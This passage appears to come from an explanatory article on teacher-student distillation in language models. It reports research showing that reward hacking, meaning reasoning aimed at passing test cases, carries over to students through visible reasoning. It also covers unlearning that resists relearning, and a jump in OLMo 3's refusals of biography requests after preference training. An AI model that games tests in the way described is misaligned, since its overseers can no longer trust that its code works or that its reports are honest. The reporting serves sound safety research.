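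According to Azarbal and colleagues, however, the reasoning before those answers mentioned the test cases in half of the examples and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. The teacher's hidden prompt accounted for this concern with tests. The student saw only a neutral prompt, so it learned to bring up tests without such a prompt. It could copy this part of the teacher's behaviour completely because the reasoning was in the text.

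Training other models on the same examples made GPT-4o hack more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. Every model still hacked more than it did after training with the system prompt in place. Subliminal learning should hardly pass between different base models, so the researchers conclude that it can't be the whole explanation. One reader of the post suggested that training changes a model's reasoning more than its final answers. If so, a model that already reasons about hacking would learn mainly from the honest final answers.

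This experiment shows that even perfect filtering of final answers can leave a harmful habit in the training data. It only suggests that the visible reasoning carries the habit, because Azarbal and colleagues did not train a student on the answers without the reasoning. They also tested only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

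### Abilities that stay behind

Distillation can also keep an unwanted ability from passing to the student. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. Existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

Lee and colleagues trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to behave almost exactly like their teacher. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster. The other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

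Distillation also worked when the teacher still had latent knowledge of Korean. The researchers suppressed the language in the bilingual model with one of three standard methods, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The new model was much slower to relearn Korean than the suppressed one. The same was true for multiplication and division when those were suppressed in a model that kept addition and subtraction. Distillation helped less when the original suppression had worked badly.

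Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ stands for the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to erase. At its strongest setting, this resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

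These experiments show that a small student with fresh weights need not inherit an ability that its teacher has stopped displaying. Results on a benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous weapons suggest the same is true of more realistic models. But the experiments with number sequences are a reason for caution when the student shares its teacher's starting weights. Such a student may keep abilities of its own that its outputs don't reveal, and may also acquire some of its teacher's.

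### Where the analogy with robots breaks down

A driving teacher can't add a hidden pedestrian to the student's camera image, but a language model teacher can write down the fact it relied on. If engineers keep the teacher's search results in the training text, the student can learn to draw an answer from a source instead of producing it without one. This works only if the student has a source in deployment. The self-distilled students that cited solutions they had never received show how easily a student can learn a teacher's wording without having the information behind it.

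A student with a search tool can also look up the missing fact or ask the user, provided that training teaches it when to do so. Most of the robots couldn't do this, because their sensors were fixed and they often had no way to observe the hidden fact.

Some of the gap between teacher and student also comes from a difference in capability, which a larger student or better training can reduce, though neither would have helped in Poisoned Doors. Yu and colleagues gave a student the same hint as the teacher and identified the fifth of tokens on which the two still differed most. Leaving those tokens out of distillation cut the gain after 100 steps to about half its usual size, while leaving out a random fifth made almost no difference. This suggests that much of what a student gains is real skill. Facts seem harder to add, since *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training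 on facts about new people quickly damaged a model's knowledge of those it had already learned about, and that mixing in old examples only partly prevented this.

Finally, developers usually follow imitation with training on preferences or rewards. This is easier for a language model than for a robot with cameras, because it requires only text and a way to score it. Becker and colleagues tested successive public versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. After imitation, the model refused to write 9 of 500 biographies, and 31% of its claims had support. After preference training, it refused 200. After reinforcement learning, it refused 229, and 52% of its claims had support. Accuracy hardly changed on the descriptions of other subjects.

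Later training can therefore undo some of the overconfidence that imitation causes, but how well it does so depends on what that training rewards. Becker and colleagues cite an argument that common training and testing methods favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. Rewarding correct final answers would also not discourage the suspicious reasoning in Azarbal and colleagues' examples, because those examples all ended in an honest answer.
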